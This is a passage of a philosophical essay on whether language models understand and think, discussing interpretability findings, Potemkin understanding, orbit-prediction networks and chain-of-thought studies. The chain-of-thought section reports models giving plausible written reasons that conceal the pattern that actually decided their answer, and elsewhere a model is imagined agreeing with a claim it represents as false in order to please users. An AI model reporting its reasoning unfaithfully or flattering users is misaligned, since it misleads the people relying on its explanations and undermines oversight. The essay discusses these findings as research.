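It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point where the rotation ended. A perfect match scores 1. But 14 is only about 3.2 degrees away from 13 and scores 0.998, so one circle can barely tell them apart. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose it used just one more, on which every number turns 20 times as far:

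| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The fast circle separates 13 from 14 but places 13 close to 30, while the slow circle keeps 13 and 30 well apart. Only the right answer matches perfectly on both circles. The real network used five speeds, which made the gap between the right answer and the other candidates much clearer.

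Nanda and colleagues also worked out when this method appeared. At various points in training, they disabled either the circular calculation or everything else and measured what the remaining part could do. The circular method had been forming gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an explanation in which the two methods compete and training favours the more efficient one. This explanation correctly predicted that a network could go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of examples.

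Beckmann and Queloz argue that this network meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding. It replaced many separate facts with a true principle that unifies them, and it can apply that principle to new sums. The principle isn't the only one available, though. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that networks solve the task by one of two methods, called "Clock" and "Pizza".

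The network does well on the compression account but poorly on Woodward's. It can't work out 55 plus 71 on a clock with 114 hours, because it can't take that question as input. A pocket calculator also applies a general method to sums it has never met, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network found its method in examples, while engineers built the calculator's in. But that difference is in how the methods arose, and an exact copy of the finished network would do the same sums in the same way. The experiment is much stronger evidence against the claim that training can only produce memorised answers than it is for understanding, because the network first memorised answers and later replaced them with a general method.

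A model's method for solving a problem stops developing when training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call understanding that relies on such a fixed method crystallised, and contrast it with fluid understanding, which is finding a new principle when a new kind of problem comes up. The usual test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a few coloured grids illustrate a rule that the solver has to work out. Beckmann and Queloz write that models tend to do poorly on these puzzles, but later models that write a chain of thought have scored much higher on the original version. High scores are some evidence of fluid understanding, although they don't show what principle, if any, a model used.

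### Shortcuts beside the principle

Commercial models rarely use a single method to answer a question. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is near 92, another computes that it ends in 95, and a third computes that its last digit is 5. Together they produce 95. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another leads from his name to basketball.

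Beckmann and Queloz call this a motley mix of mechanisms. Some apply principles, some retrieve memorised text and some rely on crude associations, and they run side by side with little central control. A different kind of experiment supports this view. When researchers removed weights that mattered only for particular inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given.

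A model can therefore contain a good mechanism that does not determine its answer. Researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of simple arguments correctly, but mechanisms that responded to the content could override it. The models were more likely to accept a valid argument about apples being fruit than an equally valid one with the absurd premise that all vegetation is an institution.

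This makes it hard to give a yes or no answer to whether a model understands logic, because the model as a whole sometimes goes wrong even though the circuit does the right thing. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people also rely on shortcuts, but they think people can notice this and override the shortcuts in favour of a simpler explanation that covers more. They conclude that success on many questions, or even the discovery of a principled circuit, isn't enough reason to trust a model as we would trust a person who understood the subject. That seems right about trust, but it is less clear that it counts against understanding, since a doctor who knows why a drug works may still prescribe it out of habit when she is tired.

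### Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to follow it

If a model uses both shortcuts and principles, it might explain a concept well but be unable to apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for this failure in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

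Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam can test a person's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can pass the same exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

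Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to judge whether something was an example of it, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The models produced wrong examples 40 percent of the time, though the rate varied from 23 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62 percent for Qwen2-VL. They also failed at editing 40 percent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues give a failure rate of 0.55 for recognising examples, but on their scale 1 is as bad as guessing, so the models were wrong about 27 percent of the time.

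In another test, the models judged their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, while o3-mini, which writes a chain of thought before answering, did so less than 2 percent of the time.

The study assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which isn't always true, as the boy who recites the boiling-point explanation shows. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and also looked at cases where a model had both defined the concept and recognised several examples, but the results improved only modestly. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly, and a model that is right nine times out of ten would get all ten right only about a third of the time.

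The comparison with people is the weakest part of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues. They give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but no scores for people on the same tasks. Some of the failures may have more to do with perception than with understanding, since rhymes depend on sounds and a model receives tokens, but that can't explain the mistakes in game theory.

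They also had models write new questions, answer them and mark the answers, and found that about 31 percent of the marks were wrong. They call this a lower limit on misunderstanding. In their example, a model correctly says that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then fails to agree with that statement. Such a slip shows a lack of understanding only if a model that understands cousins never makes one, and nobody holds people to that standard.

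The results are still a good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof that a model understands. They don't show that the models could only recite definitions, because a model limited to that would do much worse than 60 percent at producing examples on request. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models fail in late 2026. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the percentages, and it applies to any new model that does well on tests designed for people.

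### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits makes the same step from prediction to explanation.

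Researchers trained the type of network used in language models only on the simulated positions of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then trained it a little further to give the force on each planet. Its answers were poor, although this task should be easy for a network that has already learned Newton's law, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

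Vafa and colleagues then applied a program that searches for formulas to fit data to the network's answers for five samples of solar systems, and it found a different formula for each. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb.

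Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals therefore started out as unrelated tokens, and the network had to learn which were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, so that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. The network had little chance of finding a law about distance because it couldn't measure distance accurately.

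Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some random errors so that the networks would learn to recover from small mistakes. A network given the last 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well, so its model was something like Kepler's. When a network was given only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly but the ellipse less well, which is closer to Newton's approach.

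This is good evidence that such networks can learn to represent forces. It is less impressive as a discovery of Newton's law, because Liu and colleagues chose two positions knowing that the law needs only two to calculate the next. They also found the forces with probes, which leaves open whether the network uses them. Vafa and colleagues had set the harder test of whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task.

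The network that resembled Newton also predicted orbits less accurately than the one that resembled Kepler, because small errors in the last two positions affected it more. Training on prediction alone therefore didn't favor computing forces. On the dependence account, Newton's understanding is still deeper, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's and not the other way round. It also lets an astronomer answer more what-if questions, such as where the Earth would go next if the Sun suddenly lost half its mass. An astronomer who knew only the old ellipses couldn't answer that.

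Neither study tested what a commercial language model understands about orbits. Such a model's training text contains Newton's law in thousands of places, so the model doesn't have to discover it. It could still state the law and fail to apply it, as GPT-4o did with the rhyme scheme.

### Colour without sight

All of this evidence concerns a system's internals or its abilities. Some people think neither would be enough for understanding without a body or conscious experience. They might say that a model that has never seen red can't understand "red", however well it uses the word.

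Imagine a lighting engineer who has been blind from birth. She knows that orange is closer to red than to blue, that ripe tomatoes are usually red, and that a red dress will look almost black under a pure green lamp. When a sighted director has to ask her what would happen to the dress if they swapped the lamps, she answers correctly and explains which light the dye reflects. She doesn't know what red looks like, but it would be strange to say that she doesn't understand the sentence "The dress is red", or why the dress goes dark.

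So a person can understand a good deal about something without having experienced it. The engineer's understanding has a specific gap, but calling it a failure to understand colour would hide how much she knows. The same may be true of a model trained only on text, such as the one that could work out codes for shades of blue from a few examples of red.

However, the engineer has a body and four other senses, while a model trained only on text has no body or senses at all. She can think of red as a warm colour because she has felt warmth, so her case leaves open the possibility that understanding requires some kind of experience. Chen and colleagues mention an example that seems to support this. A person may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still understand it much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The engineer could get the same benefit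 by holding them. A text-only model can compare the two numbers, but it has never held or seen anything.

It is unclear what the bowling ball adds. If it makes the person better at answering questions about the solar system, a model could in principle acquire that ability in some other way. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar about love. Perhaps people can form an accurate idea of love only by feeling it, but their understanding could still consist in the idea, with the feeling only the way they acquired it. If the bowling ball adds only a vivid impression, anyone who makes that impression a condition of understanding has to explain why an astronomer who can't form mental images understands the Sun less well than a child at a planetarium.

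The requirement is more plausible when someone wants to understand the experience itself. A doctor who has never lost anyone may understand why a widower can't sleep, and may predict better than his friends do when he will start eating properly again. The widower can still reasonably tell her that she doesn't understand what losing someone is like.

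## Whether models think: inference, association and rationality

A hiker who understands why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain still understands it when she is asleep. Thinking, however, takes place over time. When she reaches the hut, she may think that the air is thin, so the water will boil at a lower temperature and the pasta will need a few more minutes. Or the pasta may remind her of her grandmother, and thinking of her grandmother may remind her of a funeral.

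In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) treat thinking as moving between thoughts, not just having them. They count momentary judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs and desires, and none of these has to be conscious. Both of the hiker's trains of thought therefore count as thinking. The one about boiling is inference, because each thought supports the next, while the one about her grandmother is association, in which one thought merely brings up another.

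Evidence that a model represents something doesn't establish that it thinks, because a model could have an internal state that represents Zermatt and never move from it to another thought. A lack of senses may not rule out thinking. Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a thinker with no senses is possible in principle, although he doesn't argue directly that language models think.

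### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue from two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

They conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think. Both premises can be true of something that doesn't think, though they may look contradictory. Similarly, if Tom always wears a tie to parties and doesn't own a tie, he doesn't go to parties.

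Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. They defend the second premise by arguing that a model's evidence is about words, since it learns from text which words tend to follow which. If it thinks anything about Zermatt, though, it would be drawing a conclusion about a village from evidence about words, and so confusing words with the things they stand for.

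Stoljar and Zhang allow that the model's conclusions might be about words too, in which case its inferences could be correct. They think this does little to help the case for machine thought, because the model would be thinking only about tokens. But a model that reasoned correctly about tokens would be a rational thinker, so the second premise would be false, and the argument would show at most that the model doesn't think about villages.

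The second premise also assumes that a model's reasoning must start from the same kind of thing it was trained on. In reply to similar arguments, Goldstein and Levinstein say that what matters is whether training on patterns produces something more sophisticated than patterns. A pupil who learns geography from marks on paper doesn't later reason from premises about ink. If a model has a state that represents the altitude of Zermatt, and that state leads to one that represents a boiling point, the step starts from a claim about the village.

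The first premise is that thinkers are rational. Stoljar and Zhang present this as true by and large, not by definition, so it is compatible with the many experiments in which people make predictable mistakes in reasoning. To support it, they imagine an individual who never responds correctly to evidence and whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to suppose that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an outrageously irrational one.

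### Whether bad reasoning is still reasoning

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise with an argument of their own:

1. Anyone who is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.
2. Anyone who is making incorrect inferences is making inferences.
3. Anyone who is making inferences is thinking.

So anyone who is being irrational is thinking. The second step needs defending, because a noun with an adjective attached doesn't always name a kind of the same thing. A counterfeit banknote, for example, isn't a banknote. But a teacher who marks an inference in a pupil's homework as wrong still accepts that the pupil made an inference.

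That argument is convincing about the pupil, who presumably gets other things right, but Stoljar and Zhang were talking about someone who never does. If the numbers on every page of the homework bore no relation to the sums, the teacher might well decide that the child was just drawing numbers. Stoljar and Zhang can therefore accept that a bad inference is an inference and still deny that a mind could consist only of bad inferences.

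A better case against Stoljar and Zhang is a creature that is always wrong in a systematic way. Suppose it reasons about every subject in this way: if it has rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet; so it has rained. This is affirming the consequent, and it is invalid because a hose could also have wet the ground. Unlike the child's numbers, which don't depend on the sums, the creature's conclusions depend on its premises, so it seems natural to say that it thinks, though badly. Stoljar and Zhang might reply that wet ground is some evidence of rain.

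Gottlieb and colleagues also point out that "not rational" can mean two things. A gambler who expects a win because he has lost ten times is irrational, while a rock is arational, meaning that standards of good reasoning don't apply to it. Rocks don't think, but other arational things could have minds that only associate. Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models have minds of this kind, if they have minds.

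### Three standards of inference

Philosophers disagree about what makes a step from one thought to another an inference. Gottlieb and colleagues consider three accounts and argue that all of them allow for bad inferences.

Paul Boghossian's account is the most demanding. The hiker infers that the pasta will take longer only if she *takes* the lower boiling point to support that conclusion and draws it for that reason. She can do this, he says, without thinking about her own thoughts. This requirement explains why we can hold her responsible for reasoning poorly. If she takes something to be a good reason when it isn't, she has still inferred, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent has still seen the stick.

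Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum think most inference is less intellectual than this. They describe a "bare inferential transition" between mental states with a sentence-like structure. It happens because a rule built into the mind applies to that structure, and it needn't be conscious or slow. "The chair is black" and "The couch is brown" have the same structure, so the same rule can apply to both. A mind can have such a rule and seldom follow it if other things keep interfering.

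Researchers disagree about whether the rule has to be a good one. Gottlieb and colleagues think that affirming the consequent could be built into a mind, so a creature that always reasoned that way would be making inferences. Millière and Buckner describe the same account as requiring a logical rule geared towards preserving truth. On that reading, the creature isn't making inferences, and Stoljar and Zhang's first premise looks much more plausible.

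Cameron Buckner, who co-wrote that survey, gives the least demanding account of inference, designed to include animals and infants. Lions usually leave giraffes alone because a kick can be fatal, but the lions of one game reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them. When a lioness sees a giraffe in the riverbed, she judges that this is a case of the same kind and attacks. Buckner would call this an inference even if the sand turned out to be too shallow and the giraffe kicked her. He thinks inference is a refined form of association, with no sharp line between them. If he is right, showing that a system only associates doesn't show that it can't infer.

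### A test for association

Gottlieb and colleagues propose testing what kind of step a mind is making by looking at what can change that step. Their test doesn't rely on any of the three accounts.

Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and is violently sick. The smell now makes her feel ill. She later learns that somebody had poisoned the dish and the fish was harmless, but the smell still makes her feel ill. Reasons don't break an association. On the view that Gottlieb and colleagues adopt, only two things do:

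- Extinction. A dog that has learned to expect food at the sound of a bell stops salivating if the bell rings often enough without food.
- Counterconditioning. The association acquires an opposite value, as when a dog stops leaving the yard because its collar gives it a shock each time.

If either of these can directly change a step but reasons can't, the step is probably associative. The word "directly" excludes brain damage, which can break any kind of step.

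They then consider ways of changing a model's behavior. Further training on text looks like extinction. A model trained only on Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", but it will stop after enough training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely appear together. Training on human ratings looks like counterconditioning. If a model has learned "That's a stupid question" from internet forums, low ratings will make it less likely to write that. Changing the randomness setting affects everything the model writes, so it isn't directed at any particular step. They compare this change to an electrode that makes someone think of food whenever she does mathematics.

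The remaining case, conversation, is the hard one. Suppose a user tells a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asks what goes with 4. The model answers 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning, and not much like learning by association. They also grant that "Baltimore is not in Texas" is a reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, but they argue that it can't be the model's own reason for changing its answer, because acting for a reason requires believing it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, and the weights don't change during a conversation.

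They consider a weaker requirement, under which a remark gives the model a reason just by redirecting its attention. But according to the account of attention they discuss, we can assess a shift of attention as rational only if it results from an inference, so the weaker requirement still depends on the original question of whether models make inferences.

They conclude that if models think, they probably do so only by association. They still count association as thinking, because when the word "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind, we say that it made us think of lawyers.

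The argument depends heavily on the claim that a model can't come to believe anything during a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein's reply to Helton applies here too: a model's activations respond to the prompt even though its weights are frozen. Gottlieb and colleagues count brief judgements as thoughts, and a temporary state in the activations might function as a judgement. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed turns off for a reason, even if she has forgotten the closure a month later. Frozen weights don't rule out such a state being a judgement, so Gottlieb and colleagues need a further argument that it can't be one.

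The test also has trouble with fixed rules. The small network that adds on a clock face seems to pass the test for association, because only more training, not argument, would change its method. Yet turning numbers into angles and adding them is very different from feeling sick at a smell. How a process responds to training tells us little about what the process is, since the same kind of training can produce a habit or an algorithm.

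### Looking for rules inside the network

Millière and Buckner take a more direct approach by looking at the steps themselves, using a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A content-specific step depends on what the thoughts are about, as when a model has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Other steps work the same way whatever the subject, such as inferring "B" from "If A, then B" and "A". Association is typically content-specific.

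Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found an intermediate representation of Texas. When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so it does go through Texas to reach its answer. This movement between representations could still be association, since a link from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas and "capital" to Austin would produce the same result.

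In a similar study of rhyme, the same researchers suppressed Claude's early state for "rabbit", and Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's processing never extends past the next word. However, the rhyme may have come by association, as a poet's rhymes may.

Better evidence of rules comes from a network that researchers trained on small symbolic programs. A program might set *a* equal to *b*, *b* equal to *c* and *c* equal to 7, and the network has to give the value of *a*. The network first used shallow tricks tied to particular content, but later developed a mechanism that follows the chain from one variable to the next, whichever letters and numbers are in it. Gottlieb and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that networks of this type don't bind variables in this way. The newer result shows that they can, at least when trained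 on programs.

The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Some of them attach a kind of abstract label to each person or thing in a passage and to whatever belongs to it. In a passage where the cook lives in Zermatt and the guide in Chamonix, the labels link each person to the right town. But information about vegetables that a model learned in training can still override its circuit for simple arguments.

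People have the same weakness. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and they find a logic puzzle about cards much easier when it is framed as catching underage drinkers. Models show both effects, and they tend to be less confident on the problems that take people longer. If this meant that models don't infer, it would mean that people don't either. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account predicts such cases, because it allows a mind to have a rule that other processes often override. The circuit may not qualify as a rule in their sense, though, since nobody has shown that the states it works on have a sentence-like structure.

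Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, which examines abduction, the inference from evidence to a likely explanation of it. Someone who finds footprints by the window and no laptop on the desk, for example, may infer a burglary. Floridi and colleagues argue that a model asked about the footprints will say "burglary" because people who write about such scenes say it. In their view, the model samples from the statistics of its training text, without logical rules or a representation of the world, and its output looks like reasoning because that text is full of reasoning.

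This may be true of many answers, but as a general claim about what happens inside a model, it doesn't fit well with the variable-tracking network or Othello-GPT. Both learned more from their training sequences than which symbol tends to come next. Floridi and colleagues also say that a model only proposes explanations and doesn't check them against the facts. But a detective who names the most likely culprit has made an inference, even if someone else has to go and look for the laptop.

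### Whether the written steps produce the answer

The most obvious challenge to Gottlieb and colleagues' verdict comes from models that write a chain of thought before answering, which they don't discuss. Such models do better at reasoning tasks, including competition mathematics that requires valid proofs. But Gottlieb and colleagues do warn against concluding too quickly how a system does something from the fact that it can do it. For example, human vision has to solve problems that call for inference, but when a person sees a chair, her visual system solves them and she hasn't inferred anything herself.

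The chain of thought seems different because the model writes out its steps. It may go from altitude to pressure, from pressure to boiling point, and from there to cooking time. If those written steps produce the answer, the model is doing something very like what the hiker did.

The written tokens help a model by letting it take more steps than fit into a single pass, but they could do this without serving as reasons for the answer. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained models to write rows of meaningless dots in place of a chain of thought. The dots gave the network more room to compute, which was enough to solve some specially designed problems. Millière and Buckner report other research showing that a chain's logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. Some models even did better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains.

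A chain of thought can also leave out what decided the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. People do this too, as when a manager prefers a candidate because they went to the same school but sincerely cites her experience as the reason.

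The obvious way to test whether a model uses a step in its written reasoning is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has written that the pressure at the hut is 70 percent of its sea-level value, and a researcher changes this to 50 percent. The model was using that step if the boiling point in its answer falls accordingly, and not if the answer stays the same. Researchers at Anthropic made similar changes in 2023, inserting mistakes into chains of thought or cutting them short, and the effect on the answers varied widely from task to task.

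Whether a model's written chain of thought is its actual reasoning or a story told afterwards depends on the problem, and probably most on whether the model could have reached the answer without writing anything down. The evidence as of 2026 supports neither view as a general claim. A calculation too long for one pass has to go through some intermediate steps, although the written steps may not be an accurate record of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that some recent findings suggest chains can be counterproductive.

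When the answer does follow the edited step, it is hard to maintain that models only associate. A consideration about air pressure has changed the conclusion as it should, without any further training. This meets something like Buckner's standard. It may also meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's if the step goes through a general mechanism, but researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out. It doesn't establish that the model takes the pressure to support the conclusion, as Boghossian requires, because a model, like a person, can write "therefore" without taking one thing to support another.

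### Rock, paper, scissors

Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, argue that language models, as currently designed, cannot have thoughts. They imagine a user who asks a chatbot to play rock, paper, scissors and to choose silently. The chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user then asks what it chose. The example raises the question of whether the chatbot had really made a choice when it said it had.

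Jahrens and Martinetz define a thought as hidden information that influences what comes next and that the visible conversation doesn't already determine. They add the last condition to separate thoughts from reflexes and fixed habits. For example, if a friend says she has chosen something without saying what, her choice is a fact about her that the conversation doesn't reveal.

A standard language model can't meet that condition. Its activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so anyone with the same model and the same transcript can recompute them exactly. Jahrens and Martinetz express this with a measure called conditional mutual information:

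I(state; output | text) = 0

Once we know the text, we learn nothing more about what the model will say next by reading its internal state. If rock, paper and scissors are equally likely given the conversation, our uncertainty is about 1.58 bits, the amount of information needed to pick one of three options. Reading the friend's mind would reduce it to zero, but reading the model's activations leaves it at 1.58, because the choice happens only when the program draws a token at random.

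They add that training also encourages this. Of all the people who might have had this conversation, some would have chosen rock, some paper and some scissors. A model trained to predict text learns that spread, not any one person's choice. In their example, ChatGPT-4 claims to have decided, but it made different choices when they continued the same conversation three times.

The mathematics is right, and so is the conclusion about the game. If a model outputs a claim to have silently picked one of three equally likely options, with nothing written down anywhere, the claim is false. But the word "thought" in the title covers much more than such choices. If someone asks the hiker for 17 times 24, the question and her knowledge of arithmetic determine that she will arrive at 408, but she has still thought about it. Jahrens and Martinetz's definition excludes her calculation. It also excludes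 the model's intermediate state for Texas, because the prompt determines that state, even though changing it changes the answer.

The definition has an odd consequence for people too. If the brain is deterministic, the friend's choice is hidden only because we can't observe everything that has ever happened to her. With a complete enough record, we could predict that she would say "scissors", and by this definition she would then have no thoughts, although nothing about her would have changed. Jahrens and Martinetz reply that allowing determined thoughts wouldn't help the model settle on one option in the game. That is true, but the hiker's multiplication doesn't involve choosing between equally good options, and neither does most thinking.

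They propose giving each conversation its own random number at the start and training the model to make choices consistent with it, but they leave testing this to future work. They also accept that a hidden chain of thought already solves the problem in the game, although it forces the model to put its decisions into words. The model can write "paper" where the user can't see it and read it back when asked, provided the software keeps that text for the next turn. A forgetful person could do the same with a slip of paper in her pocket, and everyone would still say she had chosen.

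## Whether answering a prompt counts as thinking about its subject

A chatbot asked why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain could arrive at a good reply in different ways. It might only react to the words, as a man says "Fine, thanks" to a colleague without noticing what she asked. It might track what the words are about, so that its reply depends on the air pressure and not on how the question is phrased. Or it might have the water in mind, meaning that something inside the model stands for the water and is available for whatever the model does next. A system can do one of these without the others, as a barometer tracks air pressure without having anything in mind.

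### Every reply written down in advance

Ned Block's Blockhead, a machine that looks up each reply in a table, is meant to show that good replies aren't enough for thought. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. The machine would answer the question about the mountain, and any follow-up about pressure cookers, as well as a physicist. Block concluded that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

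Nobody could build a system that stores a reply for every possible conversation. Suppose only ten tokens would make sense at each point in a conversation. An exchange of a hundred tokens could then go 10^100 ways, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Llama 3 70B has only 70 billion weights, far too few to store all those replies, so it has to use the same weights for many different questions.

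Researchers can test for this sharing. In Blockhead's table, the entry for the capital of France is separate from the entry for the language people speak there, so changing one leaves the other as it was. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude by replacing part of its internal state for France with the corresponding part for China while it processed prompts about France. The same edit changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave, each to the right answer for China. They made 192 such swaps, using countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed as it should in 76 of them, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the edit. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, where the state they edited was only weakly active before the edit.

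The test shows that Claude isn't a Blockhead, at least about countries. It doesn't show that Claude thinks about France, because a spreadsheet in which one cell feeds three formulas would also pass, and nobody believes a spreadsheet thinks about France.

### Sorting possibilities

To test whether a reply tracks the subject of a question, we need an account of what a subject is. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that a subject is a way of sorting possibilities into groups, where two possibilities belong together if they are exactly alike as far as the subject is concerned. If the subject is how many stars there are, all possibilities with a billion stars form one group, however much they differ in other ways, and all those with a billion and one form another. A statement is about the number of stars if it can't be true in one member of a group and false in another. "There are more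 than a million stars" meets this condition, but "Some stars are red" doesn't.

The boiling point of pure water depends on the pressure, so possible situations can be grouped by pressure, whatever the color of the kettle. Each prompt describes a possible situation, at least roughly. If a model tracks the boiling point, it should give the same answer to two prompts that describe situations with the same pressure, and different answers if the boiling points differ.

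Rewording the question tests the first half of this. "Why does my kettle boil early up in the Alps?" should get the same explanation as the original question, and so should a version in French or one that mentions the kettle's colour. The question is so common that a model that only reacted to words would probably pass too, so failing the test would be more informative than passing it.

The second half needs cases in which height suggests one answer and pressure another:

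| Where the water is | Boiling point | Answer based on height alone |
|---|---|---|
| An open hut at 3,000 metres | 90 °C | 90 °C |
| The same hut, sealed and kept at sea-level pressure | 100 °C | 90 °C |
| The cabin of a passenger jet at 11,000 metres | about 92 °C | about 63 °C |
| A chamber on a beach, pumped down to half of sea-level pressure | about 82 °C | 100 °C |

The figure for the jet assumes a cabin pressure equal to that outdoors at about 2,400 metres. The question gives only the jet's altitude, so a model has to supply the cabin pressure itself.

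In his 2014 book on aboutness, Stephen Yablo argued that a statement's subject also depends on the different ways it could be true or false. "Either it's snowing or it isn't" and "Either the kettle is on or it isn't" are both true in every possibility, so Lewis's condition can't separate them, but one is about the weather and the other is about a kettle. This suggests checking a model's reasons as well as its numbers. Water boils at 92 degrees in an open hut at 2,400 metres because of the altitude, and in the jet because pumps hold the cabin at the air pressure found at that height. If a model gives 92 degrees for the jet because the air outside is thin, its answer is correct but its explanation is not.

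Another test is to ask why water boils at a *higher* temperature on a mountain. A model that tracks the subject should point out that it boils at a lower temperature there, while one that only reacts to words might supply a reason, such as the colder air. But failing this test is weak evidence that a model doesn't track the subject. People who know the story of Noah often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and a model trained to please its users may agree with a claim that its internal states represent as false.

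Wrong answers can also help show whether a model is thinking about its subject. Suppose a model says that water boils at 85 degrees in the hut at 3,000 metres, which would be correct at about 4,500 metres. If the model has the altitude wrong, the mistake is about the hut, and its other answers should be wrong in the same direction, with too low an air pressure and too long a cooking time for pasta. If it says 100 degrees only because "water boils at" so often comes before "100 degrees" in its training text, the mistake comes from the wording, and its answers about air pressure and pasta may well be right.

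Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that looks up every reply in a table its programmers wrote in advance, would pass all of these tests. The tests therefore need support from evidence that the system isn't using such a table. Even then, they show only that a model tracks its subject, which isn't enough to count as having it in mind.

### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever think we should start from something much simpler. Anyone who asks ChatGPT for the capital of France can see that it understands the question and answers it. They argue that a great deal follows:

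1. ChatGPT understands and answers questions.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about that topic.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
4. Anything that answers a question performs a speech act, which is an action.
5. Anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.

They add that a system can reason if it can choose actions that serve its goals and answers that fit questions. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. If they are right, a model that explains why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain has beliefs about water, and it would be strange to deny that it was thinking about water when it answered.

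Blockhead looks like a counterexample, since it would also give correct answers. Cappelen and Dever reply that they are offering evidence for mental states, not defining them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. The possibility of a Blockhead is no better reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands us. That is a good reply to anyone who relies on the thought experiment alone. But how strong the evidence against Jones is depends on how often innocent people are found in that position, and we don't know how often systems without beliefs answer questions as well as ChatGPT does.

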